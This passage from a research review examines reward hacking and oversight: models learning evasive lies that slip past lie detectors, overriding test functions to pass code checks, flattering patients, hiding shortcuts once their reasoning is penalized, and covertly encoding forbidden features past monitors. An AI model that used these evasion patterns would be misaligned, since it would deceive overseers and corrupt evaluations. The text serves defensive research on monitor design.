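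The language model had no access to the detector, so it could learn this kind of wording only through the reward model, which needed examples of lies that the detector had missed. With 58,500 pairs of answers for training, a detector that catches 70% of lies leaves 17,550 such examples, while one that catches 95% leaves 2,925. Cundy and Gleave examined this with a stronger reward model that learned from the exact rewards. It recognized about 55% of missed lies when the detector caught 70% of lies, and about 35% when the detector caught 88%. Over the same range, the share of lies in the trained model's answers dropped from about 90% to about 25%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that the change in recognition fully explains such a large drop.

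The stronger reward model also led to more lying at a given detection rate. The 70% to 75% threshold is therefore specific to this experiment, and a developer with a better reward model may need a better detector. Language models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend with size, though all were mostly honest when the detector caught more than 90% of lies.

### Learning from its own answers or from fixed ones

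The models that lied most were trained *on-policy*, meaning on answers they sampled themselves. The method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to each question (eight here) and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If one of the eight contains an evasive lie that the reward model scores highly, similar wording becomes more common in the next round, and training can refine it further.

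DPO is *off-policy* here because it learns only from the fixed pairs of answers in the dataset. DPO models lied in under 25% of their answers at realistic detection rates, and the share rose gradually as the detector got worse. Both methods had the same labelled pairs, so the extra lying came from how GRPO used them.

DPO seems to have learned roughly how often the labels favoured lies, but not which lies escape detection. With a detector that catches 82% of lies, the labels should favour the lie in about 0.82 × 12% + 0.18 × 73% = 23% of pairs. The DPO model trained with that detector lied in 15% of its answers, which is safer than GRPO with weak detectors but only modestly better than the original model's 22%. GRPO with a detector that caught 95% of lies did better than both, at 8%. On-policy training pushes the model toward whatever the reward model scores highly, so it can increase honesty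 as well as evasion.

The KL penalty also mattered a lot under GRPO, because it kept the trained model close to a reference model that seldom lied. If the reference model had lied often, the same penalty would have helped preserve the lies. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought the lying rate close to zero, while a weak one left about 90% of answers as undetected lies. At the weakest setting, every answer followed the same template, with a note about responding with caution and then vague "initial reports". With a detector that caught about 91%, the penalty's strength mattered much less, and under DPO it made no significant difference.

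A cheaper version of the scheme skips the review and penalizes every answer the detector flags, which saves 48,600 expensive labels in a typical case. Preliminary runs gave similar results at most detection rates, but lying increased again once the detector caught more than 90% of lies. Catching that many requires a low cutoff, which also flags more truthful answers. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the reward model learns from penalties on those answers what the detector responds to besides lying.

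Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, which may be hard to achieve outside a single dataset. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested detectors that read activations or output probabilities. Their median balanced accuracy was 0.81 to 0.85 on models instructed to lie, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on models that had learned to lie through training. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of truthful answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5. The paper also corrected a calibration error in earlier work, which had reported that a probe caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of honest answers. After the correction, the probe caught 73.2% of lies at the same false-positive rate. That is close to the detection rate at which models in Cundy and Gleave's experiment switched from mostly honest to mostly deceptive.

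### Rewarding corrections with probes on a frozen copy

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as facts. They asked Gemma-3-12B for long, detailed answers about subjects such as medicine, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with access to web search, checked about 5 million claims from these answers and found 23% of them unsupported. The researchers then trained probes to predict Gemini's verdicts from Gemma's activations.

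Two of the probes work together to find the claims in an answer and flag those that are probably false. For each flagged claim, the model writes a short reply that keeps the claim, corrects it or withdraws it. Two more probes, one for corrections and one for withdrawals, score the replies by predicting whether Gemini would accept them. Their scores are the main part of the reward. The original model also serves as a text judge and blocks the reward for unreadable or vague replies.

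During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model while that copy processes the reply. The model in training can therefore raise its reward only by changing what it writes, not by changing how it represents a false claim internally.

Prasad and colleagues estimate that probe rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with about $344,000 for rewards from Gemini with web search. Prompting Gemma for a written score would also have been cheap, but in an earlier version of the project, a model trained on such scores hallucinated more than before.

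### Where the 58% comes from

The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. It included the trained model, the probes that flag claims, and a step that samples 32 replies to each flagged claim and uses the reward probes to help choose one. The table shows the average number of false claims per answer.

| Stage | False claims per answer | Contribution to the fall |
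|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model, with no corrections inserted | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained model, with corrections inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After subtracting the claims that the corrections resolved | 7.4 | 13 points |

Only the 10 points come from a change in what the model writes without help. The reward applied to the replies, not the original answers, so even this change was a side effect of learning to correct mistakes.

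The 35 points depend on the probes running while the model writes. The system inserts each correction into the unfinished answer, and with its own corrections in context, the model makes fewer false claims in the rest of the answer. Even without any training, the original model's hallucinations fell by about 31% when it received the same flags and inserted its own corrections. More of the 58% reduction therefore comes from using the probes as monitors than from using them as rewards.

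The 13 points are a net figure. The corrections resolved about 3.1 false claims per answer, but the model also corrected or withdrew about 0.9 true claims that the probes had flagged by mistake. Before training, it kept more than a third of these true claims. Afterwards it kept almost none, probably because keeping them earned no reward. Training had taught the model to give up any claim the probes flagged, which is a new fault even though the overall result improved.

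In about 3% of answers, a mistaken correction derailed the rest of the answer. When asked about the court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model corrected a false detail, then wrongly said it had never heard of the case, and from then on alternated between discussing the case and retracting what it had written.

### What the checks found

A model can lower its number of false claims by making fewer claims. Without inserted corrections, the trained model averaged 63.4 claims per answer and the original averaged 63.6, so this doesn't explain the 10-point reduction. With corrections inserted, the average fell to 59.1, so making fewer claims may explain a small part of the 35-point reduction. Results on ten standard benchmarks were similar before and after training. In 1,000 blind comparisons, Gemini preferred the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time, which suggests that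 their general quality hadn't changed much either.

Prasad and colleagues also checked whether the probes still worked on the trained model. They used the reward probes to help choose among 32 replies, reading activations first from the frozen copy and then from the trained model. In both cases, the chosen replies resolved about 55% of the false claims the system had caught. This comparison isn't very sensitive, because a single reply drawn without selection resolved about 52%. The probes that flag claims give better evidence. With the same cutoff, they caught about 62% of the original model's false claims and about 61% of the trained model's.

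The main weakness is that Gemini both supplied the labels for the probes and graded the final results, with the same instructions and tools. As with Gao and colleagues' gold model, the final grading can't detect mistakes that the probes learned from Gemini's labels. A large shared error is less likely because Gemini had some outside evidence from web search and the researchers audited claims and corrections by hand. Still, the 58% strictly measures the fall in claims that Gemini rejects.

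### What could explain the different outcomes

The two studies differ most clearly in what their rewards favoured. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, replacing a caught lie with the truth raised the reward from −1 to 1, while disguising the lie raised it to 2. In terms of s = p + e, changing the detector's error raised the reward more than removing the lie did. The background facts included the truth, so the models didn't lie for lack of knowledge.

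Under Prasad and colleagues' rewards, a false correction that fooled the probes could earn as much as a true one, but no more. When the model didn't know the right answer, it could earn up to 0.65 by withdrawing the claim, compared with up to 0.95 for a correction. Evading the probes therefore had an advantage only where it was easier than being accurate. This explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it by changing only the incentive.

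In both studies, the probes that shaped the rewards read the original model's activations, so the choice of which model to probe doesn't explain the contrast. Cundy and Gleave's models got past the detector through wording alone. That choice does affect whether a probe remains useful after training, because developers can train models to keep their activations from triggering probes.

To test this directly, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, trained two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to stop giving harmful answers, then measured how well a probe from before training still worked. They used the AUROC, which is the chance that the probe scores a random harmful answer above a random safe one. The probe started at 0.87, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

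In some runs, gradients passed through the probe's score into the model's activations, so training could change the activations directly to lower the score. The old probe's AUROC fell to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates. A new linear probe trained on the same activations reached 0.84 to 0.86, so most of the information was still there in a form the old probe missed. After 400 updates on one model, the old probe scored 0.30, meaning it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. New linear probes still worked, and nonlinear ones did only slightly better.

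The old probe kept an AUROC of about 0.84 when the score came from a frozen copy and served only as a reward. It did about as well when the reward came from the activations of the model being trained, as long as no gradient passed through the score. So blocking the gradient seems to matter more than using a frozen copy, at least in runs of this length.

Protecting the probe did not guarantee good answers, because training could still optimize the text itself, as with any other reward. On one set of harmful requests, the frozen-copy reward reduced a separate harmfulness score from about 0.7 to 0.01, compared with 0.16 and 0.19 for the best acceptable runs with gradients. But the share of safe requests that the models answered also fell, from 98% to 80% in one model and to 86% in the other. With much longer training, the answers turned into long moralizing passages or repeated refusals, which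 received low harmfulness scores.

A shorter training run can't easily explain Prasad and colleagues' better result. Their model trained on about 11.8 million sampled replies over 360 updates, while Cundy and Gleave's GRPO models trained on 150,000 sampled answers. The comparison is rough because the studies used different learning rates and different penalties for moving away from the reference model.

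The probes also differed in their training data, with about 628,000 labelled replies for Prasad and colleagues' reward probes and 2,925 pairs of answers for the lie detector. Better probes leave the model fewer errors to exploit, and the 0.95 cap on the reward removed any benefit from pushing a score to the extreme. Even so, Prasad and colleagues accept that further optimization might eventually teach the model to evade the probes.

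### When a probe's cutoff stops working

A probe can also fail when nobody has optimized against it. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) trained models on logic puzzles that list some facts and rules and ask whether a given statement follows from them. A model could earn a fixed reward b by answering that the statement follows, even without a valid proof. It could earn the reward r for answering that the statement doesn't follow only if it listed every statement that does and a program accepted the list.

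If a model's lists are acceptable with probability p, the honest answer to a puzzle with no proof earns pr on average, and the bluff earns b. Training usually led to bluffing when b was larger than pr. As with the lie detector, the odds shifted during training, but here they shifted towards honesty because models got better at writing acceptable lists. Some runs that started with pr slightly below b ended up honest.

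Before training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe to the model's activations to tell the two kinds of puzzle apart. The probe was never part of the reward. They later applied it unchanged to ten models that had ended up bluffing on most or all of the puzzles that had no proof. It still ranked the puzzles very well, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. At its original cutoff, however, it misclassified 55% to 98% of these no-proof puzzles, matching the models' false answers.

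A small example shows how both results can be true. Suppose the cutoff is 0, and before training, puzzles without a proof score around −3 and puzzles with one score around 3. After training, they score around 1 and 5. Every puzzle without a proof still scores lower than every puzzle with one, so the ranking is perfect, but all the scores are above 0, so the probe classifies every statement as following. A new cutoff of 3 would fix this, but finding it requires newly labelled examples.

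The original cutoff still classified 91% to 99.6% of puzzles correctly in the models that stayed honest, but it failed in the models that most needed monitoring. A developer who tracked AUROC alone would not have noticed the failure, because AUROC measures only how scores are ranked.

Cundy and Gleave's detector could also still partly separate lies from truthful answers after training. With a cutoff that caught 57% of lies in the dataset, one GRPO model lied in 93% of its answers, and almost all of these answers scored below the cutoff. Many of them still scored well above truthful answers, so a lower cutoff would have caught them but raised more false alarms. In the logic puzzles, the activations had shifted without any pressure on the probe, but here training had favoured lies that scored below the cutoff. If the developers used the lower cutoff to label data for another round of training,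 the next model could learn to tell lies that score below that one too.

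## Penalizing reward hacking that a monitor detects

Cundy and Gleave's lie detector affected training only through the labels. A developer can also run a monitor on every answer during reinforcement learning and act on the ones it flags. Here the developer wants to remove reward hacking, which is easy to measure in programming tasks because a computer can run the real tests afterwards, whether or not the monitor flagged the answer.

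### A programming task with a loophole

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on programming exercises from LeetCode. An answer earned 0.5 points if the code compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. The prompt named the function that runs the tests. If an answer defined its own function with that name, the new function replaced the real one and could approve anything. The prompt didn't point this out, and the model saw no examples of cheating.

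An answer counts as a hack if it passes its own version of the tests but fails the real ones. In the first round of experiments, the untrained model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. During training it found the loophole in every run, usually within 80 to 100 steps. By step 200 it hacked in 79% of evaluation cases, and in another 14% it replaced the tests even though its solution was correct. Models trained without the loophole almost never hacked.

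### Penalties and screening

A *penalty* takes points away from each flagged answer, here the 3 points for passing the tests. *Screening* leaves flagged answers out of the update. The two have different effects under GRPO, which reinforces answers that score above their group's average. Suppose the model writes 16 answers to one problem, of which 2 are correct, 10 are wrong and 4 are hacks, and the monitor flags exactly the hacks. The table shows how far each kind of answer scores above or below the group average.

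| | Correct | Wrong | Hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | +1.9 | −1.1 | +1.9 |
| Penalty | +2.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Screening | +2.5 | −0.5 | left out |

Without a monitor, training encourages hacks as much as correct answers. The penalty discourages them, while screening only stops encouraging them.

The first round compared several monitors, with three runs for each setting. With the true labels as the monitor, hacking ended at about 0% under the penalty and 0.9% under screening, and models trained with either method solved more problems than models trained without the loophole. With a probe trained on hacks from the same environment, hacking was also 0% under the penalty, but one of the three screening runs learned to hack. The language-model judge flagged most hacks but was right only about half the time during training. It still gave some protection as a penalty, but two of its three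 screening runs learned to hack, and coding ability suffered under both methods.

Screening did leave models better at coding than the penalty did, by about 2.3 percentage points at the same monitor accuracy. This is probably because when the monitor wrongly flags a good answer, screening only discards it, whereas a penalty teaches the model to avoid it.

### How accurate the monitor has to be

The researchers also flipped some of the true labels at random. When the labels were 90% accurate, one of the three penalty runs learned to hack, and hacking averaged 15%.

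A short calculation suggests why 90% was close to the limit. Let q be the monitor's accuracy and v the share of problems that the model can solve honestly. A hack earns 3.5 points minus a penalty of 3 with probability q, and an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 3v minus the same penalty with probability 1 − q. Honest attempts therefore earn more on average when

q > 1 − v/2.

The model began with a success rate of about 20%, which puts the break-even accuracy at 90%. At a success rate of 35%, the break-even accuracy falls to 82.5%. These thresholds are averages, so they can't predict the outcome of a single run, and less accurate monitors sometimes reduced hacking too.

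The formula assumes that the monitor's errors are random. In the second round, Wong and colleagues trained for 400 steps with ten runs per setting, and ordinary penalties based on a probe or a judge failed in most runs. Models trained with the judge penalty solved 12.7% of problems, barely more than the untrained model's roughly 12%, even though the judge had classified 85.7% of answers correctly before training. Models trained with the probe penalty solved slightly fewer problems than the untrained model. Monitors with random errors did at least as well with the same or lower accuracy, which fits Gupta and Joshi's conclusion that errors do the most harm when a model can learn to trigger them.

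A comparison of judges supports the same conclusion. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B, two open language models, were almost equally accurate before training, at 85.2% and 85.7%. Models trained with GLM as the judge solved 19.4% of problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B. GLM also stayed more accurate during training. On outputs from three runs trained against Qwen3 235B, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in those runs fell by 30% to 34%.

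A simpler, partial explanation for the probe's failure is its training data. The first-round probe was trained on hacks from this same environment, while the second-round probe was trained on general examples of deception, as it would have to be if the developer didn't know about the loophole. The second-round probe caught only 51% of hacks and flagged about 10% of other answers.

### What changed during training

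Under the judge penalty, reassuring explanations after the code rose from 5% of hacks in unmonitored runs to 29%. Comments admitting that the code was broken or unfinished fell from 41.7% to 5.6%, and hacks with such comments had been easier for the judge to catch. The judge was instructed to go by what the code did and not to trust the explanations. Adding explanations and omitting admissions each correlated only weakly with the judge's mistakes, so neither alone explains its failure.

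Under the probe penalty, the model first learned to write hacks that the probe already scored too low. Later, its activations shifted too. When Wong and colleagues ran the same answers through the original and the trained model, the trained model's activations scored 0.24 lower on average, on the probe's scale of 0 to 1. The probe scored the model's activations during training, but no gradient passed through it. In Fel and colleagues' experiments, a probe used this way kept working about as well as before, but blocking the gradient evidently isn't always enough to ensure that.

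Some of this shift may have little to do with the probe. Later tests in the same environment found a shift of 0.17 in a model trained without a probe and 0.27 in a model that learned to imitate hacks from the probe runs. Practice at hacking may change how a model represents hacking, perhaps as something less deceptive. But screening with the probe produced no shift, even in runs where hacking emerged, so this explanation may be incomplete too. Whatever its cause, the shift makes the probe less accurate for developers who rely on it.

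A penalty that suppresses reward hacking can also make its probe less able to detect it. When the researchers trained a probe on hacks from three earlier runs and repeated those runs with the same random seeds, hacking never emerged and the activations didn't shift. With seven new seeds, the probe still suppressed hacking, but scores fell by 0.32. The real tests show that hacking was gone from these answers, but not that the probe would detect it if it returned.

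### Too little pressure and too much

Weak or rare penalties failed because hacking still increased the total reward. As the penalty grew relative to the other rewards, the models hacked less, but their activations shifted further. At the strongest setting, where the penalty rose in proportion to the probe's score and had twice the usual weight, 40% of runs collapsed. The models stopped hacking but also stopped doing useful work. They gave worthless answers, such as a program that only printed a greeting, because these answers received smaller penalties.

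Screening puts less pressure on the monitor, but it failed in four of ten second-round runs even with true labels. The monitor made no mistakes by its own definition. It removed wrong answers that replaced the tests but kept correct answers that also replaced them.

Screening out detected hacks creates a selection effect that could explain the failures. Suppose the model solves 20% of problems whether or not it replaces the tests, and that its own tests always pass. Screening discards the 80% of test-replacing answers that are wrong, so the ones that remain earn 3.5 points each. Answers that leave the tests alone stay in whether right or wrong, and average 1.1 points. Training therefore favors replacing the tests, which is a hack on problems the model can't solve. With a penalty instead of screening, the wrong test-replacing answers stay in at 0.5 points each, so both groups average 1.1 points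 and replacing the tests has no advantage.

Easier problems also reduced hacking. With no monitor, all ten runs on the hard problems learned to hack, compared with six of ten on the easiest set, where hacking started about 70 steps later. One reason, according to the break-even formula, is that a higher success rate makes honest attempts worth more.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, found much the same in a similar environment with two other small models. Both models tried to cheat almost immediately, but wrote tests that their own solutions failed. They went back to honest solving, earned little reward, and after about 25 steps returned to cheating with tests that always passed. The models returned to cheating sooner when the researchers limited how many correct answers could count towards each update. On easier problems, one of the two models never returned to cheating.

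Wu and Tang also built a penalty from the model's activations. They found a direction that separates everyday sentences about taking shortcuts from similar sentences that don't mention shortcuts, and penalized answers that scored above their group's average along that direction. In their experiments, the penalty suppressed hacking more robustly than removing the direction while the model was writing. The direction hardly moved during training without the penalty, even when models learned to hack. Wong and colleagues' results are a reason to check whether it moves during training with the penalty.

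### Medical advice and biographies

Wong and colleagues then tested their lessons on two other tasks. In the first, patients asked medical questions and suggested a diagnosis that was wrong half the time. The model earned 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion, and it learned to flatter patients. In the second, the model wrote short biographies and learned to invent details, because the reward gave double weight to the number of factual claims.

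The improved versions used easier training examples and a lower cutoff, which made the monitor flag more answers. They also used a stronger judge or, when the monitor was a probe, screening instead of a penalty. The table shows the change in hacking compared with no monitor.

| Task and monitor | Ordinary penalty | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice, probe | no reduction | down 22.4 points |
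| Medical advice, judge | some reduction | down 23.2 points |
| Biographies, probe | no reduction | down 9 points |
| Biographies, judge | no reduction | down 86.2 points |

Both improved medical versions reduced hacking to the level of models trained without the flawed reward, with little or no loss in accuracy. The probe worked even though it was crude. At its lower cutoff, it caught 75% of the flattering answers in a test set and wrongly flagged 48% of the others. Discarding many good answers seems to matter less here than letting bad ones through.

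The improved judge eliminated hacking in the biographies, where an answer counted as hacking if fewer than 20% of its claims were supported and its detail score was above 0.70. Many claims were still unsupported, since the supported share averaged only 32%, up from 11% without a monitor but below the 49% that models reached with a balanced reward. Some of the unsupported claims may be true, because the checker compared claims only with the first part of each person's Wikipedia page.

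The biography probe failed because it caught only about 30% of the bad answers that emerged during training, compared with 68% of those in its test data.

### Penalizing what a model says about a shortcut

In these experiments, the model answered without first writing out its reasoning. Many newer models do write it out, and their reasoning is useful to a monitor because it sometimes mentions a shortcut openly. Developers might also want to use those mentions in training.

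Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Over that run, open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this as a reason not to penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

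Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, adds that the training run was small and not part of any production model. Signs of hacking in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. If the number of hacks rose equally, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while a developer who counted mentions would have thought hacking had fallen by more than half. In a comparable run after Google removed the visibility of the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions.

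Penalizing a model's words differs from penalizing its actions. For example, suppose a shortcut earns 3 points, an honest attempt earns 1 on average, and the penalty is 3.

| | Penalty for mentioning the shortcut | Penalty for taking it |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, mentioned | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 3 | 0 |
| Honest attempt | 1 | 1 |

Under the first penalty, the model scores highest by taking the shortcut without mentioning it. Under the second, hiding the shortcut gains nothing, and the model scores highest by solving the task honestly. This assumes the monitor can recognize the shortcut from the answer alone. If the monitor finds shortcuts by reading the reasoning, a penalty meant for taking the shortcut has the same effect as a penalty for mentioning it.

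Even when training doesn't penalize the reasoning, the reasoning may not reveal reward hacking. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three models without such a penalty on tasks where the reward contradicted the instructions. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but training rewarded answers that exceeded it. The models wrote up to three times the limit, while their reasoning was mostly about staying within it. Across three such tasks, the models hacked in 87% of cases on average, and a monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the hacks.

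As a remedy, Yan and Hewitt added a description of the reward to the model's prompt. A language model wrote the description, based on what the reward seemed to favour in scored answers from training. The real incentive then came up more often in the prompted model's reasoning, and monitoring improved by 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. This made the hacking easier to see but was not aimed at stopping it.

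### Removing the reason to hide

A model can also pass hidden information from one step of a task to the next. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested this in *MONA* with a language model that reviewed loan applications by first writing notes and then making a decision. The applicant's nationality affected how the loans performed, so using it improved the model's reward. A monitor checked the notes for references to nationality. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the notes stopped mentioning nationality openly but still conveyed it in a disguised form, and it continued to influence the decisions.

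Ordinary training encourages notes that secretly encode nationality because it credits the notes with the reward that the decision later earns. Suppose decisions earn an average reward of 0.7 when the notes contain no trace of nationality and 0.8 when the notes secretly encode it. If the monitor misses the code, writing it raises the average reward by 0.1.

*MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) removes this link by training each step only on its immediate reward and an overseer's opinion of how useful the step will be later. The later reward isn't used to train the notes, so the extra 0.1 can't reinforce the code. The overseer doesn't have to detect the code, as long as it doesn't happen to prefer notes that contain it. Farquhar and colleagues found that this method prevented the hacking that ordinary training produced, without giving the overseer any additional information.

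The method's drawback is that if the overseer fails to see why an early step is useful, the model can no longer learn this from later results. It also works only between steps. Qwen3-4B replaced its tests and collected the reward within a single answer, so *MONA* would have left that incentive in place.

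## How independent the checking evaluators must be

Many of the claims of removal so far depend on a second evaluator's score, which is convincing only if that evaluator makes different mistakes from the judge. gpt-oss-120b shared the judge's mistake when it approved refusals that cited invented usage rules. Most evaluators are more independent than that but not fully independent, so it helps to know how much false improvement a given amount of shared error can produce.

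### How much false improvement a checker confirms

Let X be the true amount of a property, scored so that higher is better. The judge's score is J = X + e_J and the checker's is C = X + e_C, where e_J and e_C are their errors. Suppose X and both errors are normally distributed with variance 1, and the errors are independent of X but have correlation r with each other. A developer selects outputs by J, which raises the average of J by D.

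As with the gold score, the real share of the gain is the property's share of the judge's variance. That share is 1/(1 + 1), so X rises by D/2. For each point the judge's score gains, the checker's score gains

Cov(C, J) / Var(J) = (1 + r) / 2,

so in total it rises by D(1 + r)/2.

In best-of-16 sampling, the highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The judge's scores have a standard deviation of √2, so D is 2.50.

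| Error correlation r | Judge's gain | Checker's gain | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 1.87 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 1.25 |

The checker overstates the real gain by a factor of 1 + r, and a developer can't work out r by comparing the two scores. With r = 0.5, the checker shows 75% of the judge's gain. It would also show 75% if the errors were independent and the judge's error had a variance of only 1/3, but then all of the gain it showed would be real. The checker's gain is therefore an upper limit on the real gain, unless the errors are negatively correlated.

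Noise in the checker averages out over many outputs if it is unrelated to the judge's errors. A mediocre checker with independent errors can therefore measure the average gain better than an accurate one that shares the judge's mistakes. A yes-or-no checker's errors still shrink the measured gain. If it passes 70% of good answers and 40% of bad ones, a 20-point rise in the share of good answers raises its pass rate by only 6 points. Dividing that change by 0.3, the difference between the two pass rates, recovers the 20-point rise.

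### Adding more checkers

Suppose a developer averages ten checkers, and each one's error has a correlation of 0.5 with the judge's. The average still has a covariance of 1.5 with the judge, so the measured gain after best-of-16 sampling is still 1.87. Averaging reduces noise but does not reduce the bias from shared errors. If the checkers give different gains, the lowest is more informative than the average, because each is an upper limit when there are enough outputs to make noise unimportant.

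How much noise averaging removes depends on a different correlation, the one among the judges in the group. For k judges whose errors correlate with one another at r, the average error has a variance of (1 + (k − 1)r)/k. The same variance would come from

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent judges, which is the group's *effective number*. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured it for five open-weight models, each with two styles of prompt. The errors of these ten judges correlated at 0.21 on average, so they counted as about 3.5. At that correlation, no number of judges could count as more than 1/0.21, or 4.8. In up to 28% of comparisons between two systems, counting every vote as independent made the difference look statistically significant when a test that allowed for shared errors did not.

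*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found fewer effective votes in a more varied group. Nine judges from seven model families answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors correlated at 0.39, which made them equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could raise that number only to about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% predicted for independent judges. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority's accuracy and that prediction.

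Human annotators had an effective number of 5.8 on the same questions, more than any number of these models could reach. But the correct answer was defined as the one most annotators gave, so any mistake most of them shared counted as correct.

### Different seeds and reward-model ensembles

A checker is more independent if it differs from the judge in its random seed, training data, architecture, developer or type of evidence, listed roughly from least to most helpful. Measuring the property directly is better than any of these.

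In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each copy five times on human preferences, with a different seed each time. The resulting 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary answers. They used one of these models to pick the best of 16 summaries and scored the chosen summaries with the other reward models.

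With models of 3 billion parameters, the judge's score rose by 1.78. Scores from reward models that shared the judge's pretraining run rose 89% as much, and scores from those with other pretraining runs rose 76% as much. These percentages hardly changed between best-of-2 and best-of-64, as the bell-curve model predicts. Changing only the fine-tuning seed therefore reveals only a little of the judge's error, and changing the pretraining seed reveals more. Even 76% is an upper limit on the share of the gain that is real, because all the reward models were trained on the same comparisons.

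If reward models make partly different mistakes, a developer can also optimize against the average of several. With five models whose errors correlate at 0.5, averaging cuts the error variance from 1 to 0.6, which raises the share of the gain that is real from 50% to 1/1.6, or 62.5%. An unlimited number of such models would raise it only to 67%.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles of five reward models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed. A larger gold model had labelled the training data, and in some runs the researchers reversed 25% of the labels. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, taking the lowest, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the mean. Using the lowest score or the disagreement penalty prevented overoptimization in best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, while using the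 mean alone failed when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the lowest score and the disagreement penalty also needed a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which hurt performance.

Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic. On summaries, ensembles of reward models with different pretraining seeds beat the unoptimized model 90.0% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds and 85.3% for single reward models. But in reinforcement learning, some faults became more common however the scores were combined, because every reward model in the ensemble rewarded them. Lists appeared in about 8% of the answers in the preference data, but in roughly half of the model's answers after training. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward was factual consistency, they became shorter and included fewer numbers.

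Part of the disagreement between the studies probably arises because Coste and colleagues, like Gao and colleagues, used the same gold model to generate the labels and score the results. A penalty for disagreement among ensemble members also can't help where the members agree. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong way far from their training data.

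An ensemble can make a similar checker look more reliable than it is. In the example with five judges, a sixth reward model of the same kind would confirm 1.5/1.6, or 94%, of the ensemble's gain, compared with 75% of the gain from a single judge. But only 62.5% of the ensemble's gain is real. Averaging removed most of the errors that the judges didn't share, and what remains is mainly shared errors, which the sixth model has the most trouble detecting.

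### Different data, architectures and developers

Eisenstein and colleagues checked their results with both a larger reward model trained on the same preference comparisons as the judges and PaLM-2, a general language model not trained on those comparisons. They found more reward hacking with PaLM-2, which suggests that shared training data had concealed some of it, though the two checkers also differed in other ways. Similarly, training models on separate images reduced the transfer of adversarial examples between them more than giving them different layer sizes did.

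These factors are harder to separate in today's large models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice answers from 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Wrong answers chosen at random would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

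On the first leaderboard, sharing an architecture raised this agreement by 7.6 percentage points and sharing a developer raised it by 6.6. Agreement also rose by about 5 points when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the second leaderboard, the same difference in accuracy raised agreement by about 13.5 points, while sharing a developer raised it by only 2.2. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although they have no publicly known connection. Having different developers is therefore weak evidence that two models are independent, especially among the most accurate models.

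Hossain and colleagues found the same with recent judges. They compared leading commercial models (versions of GPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini) with smaller open-weight ones as judges of pairs of answers.

| Pair of judges | Average error correlation |
|---|---|
| Two leading models from different developers | 0.42 |
| Two Gemini models | 0.40 |
| A leading model and an open-weight one | 0.07 |

Adding five open-weight judges to six leading ones raised the group's effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. A majority vote of just GPT, Claude and Grok was still slightly more accurate than a majority vote of the mixed group, at 93.3% compared with 91.5%. However, the weaker judges may be better checkers for measuring an average gain, because their errors correlate so little with those of a leading model used as the judge.

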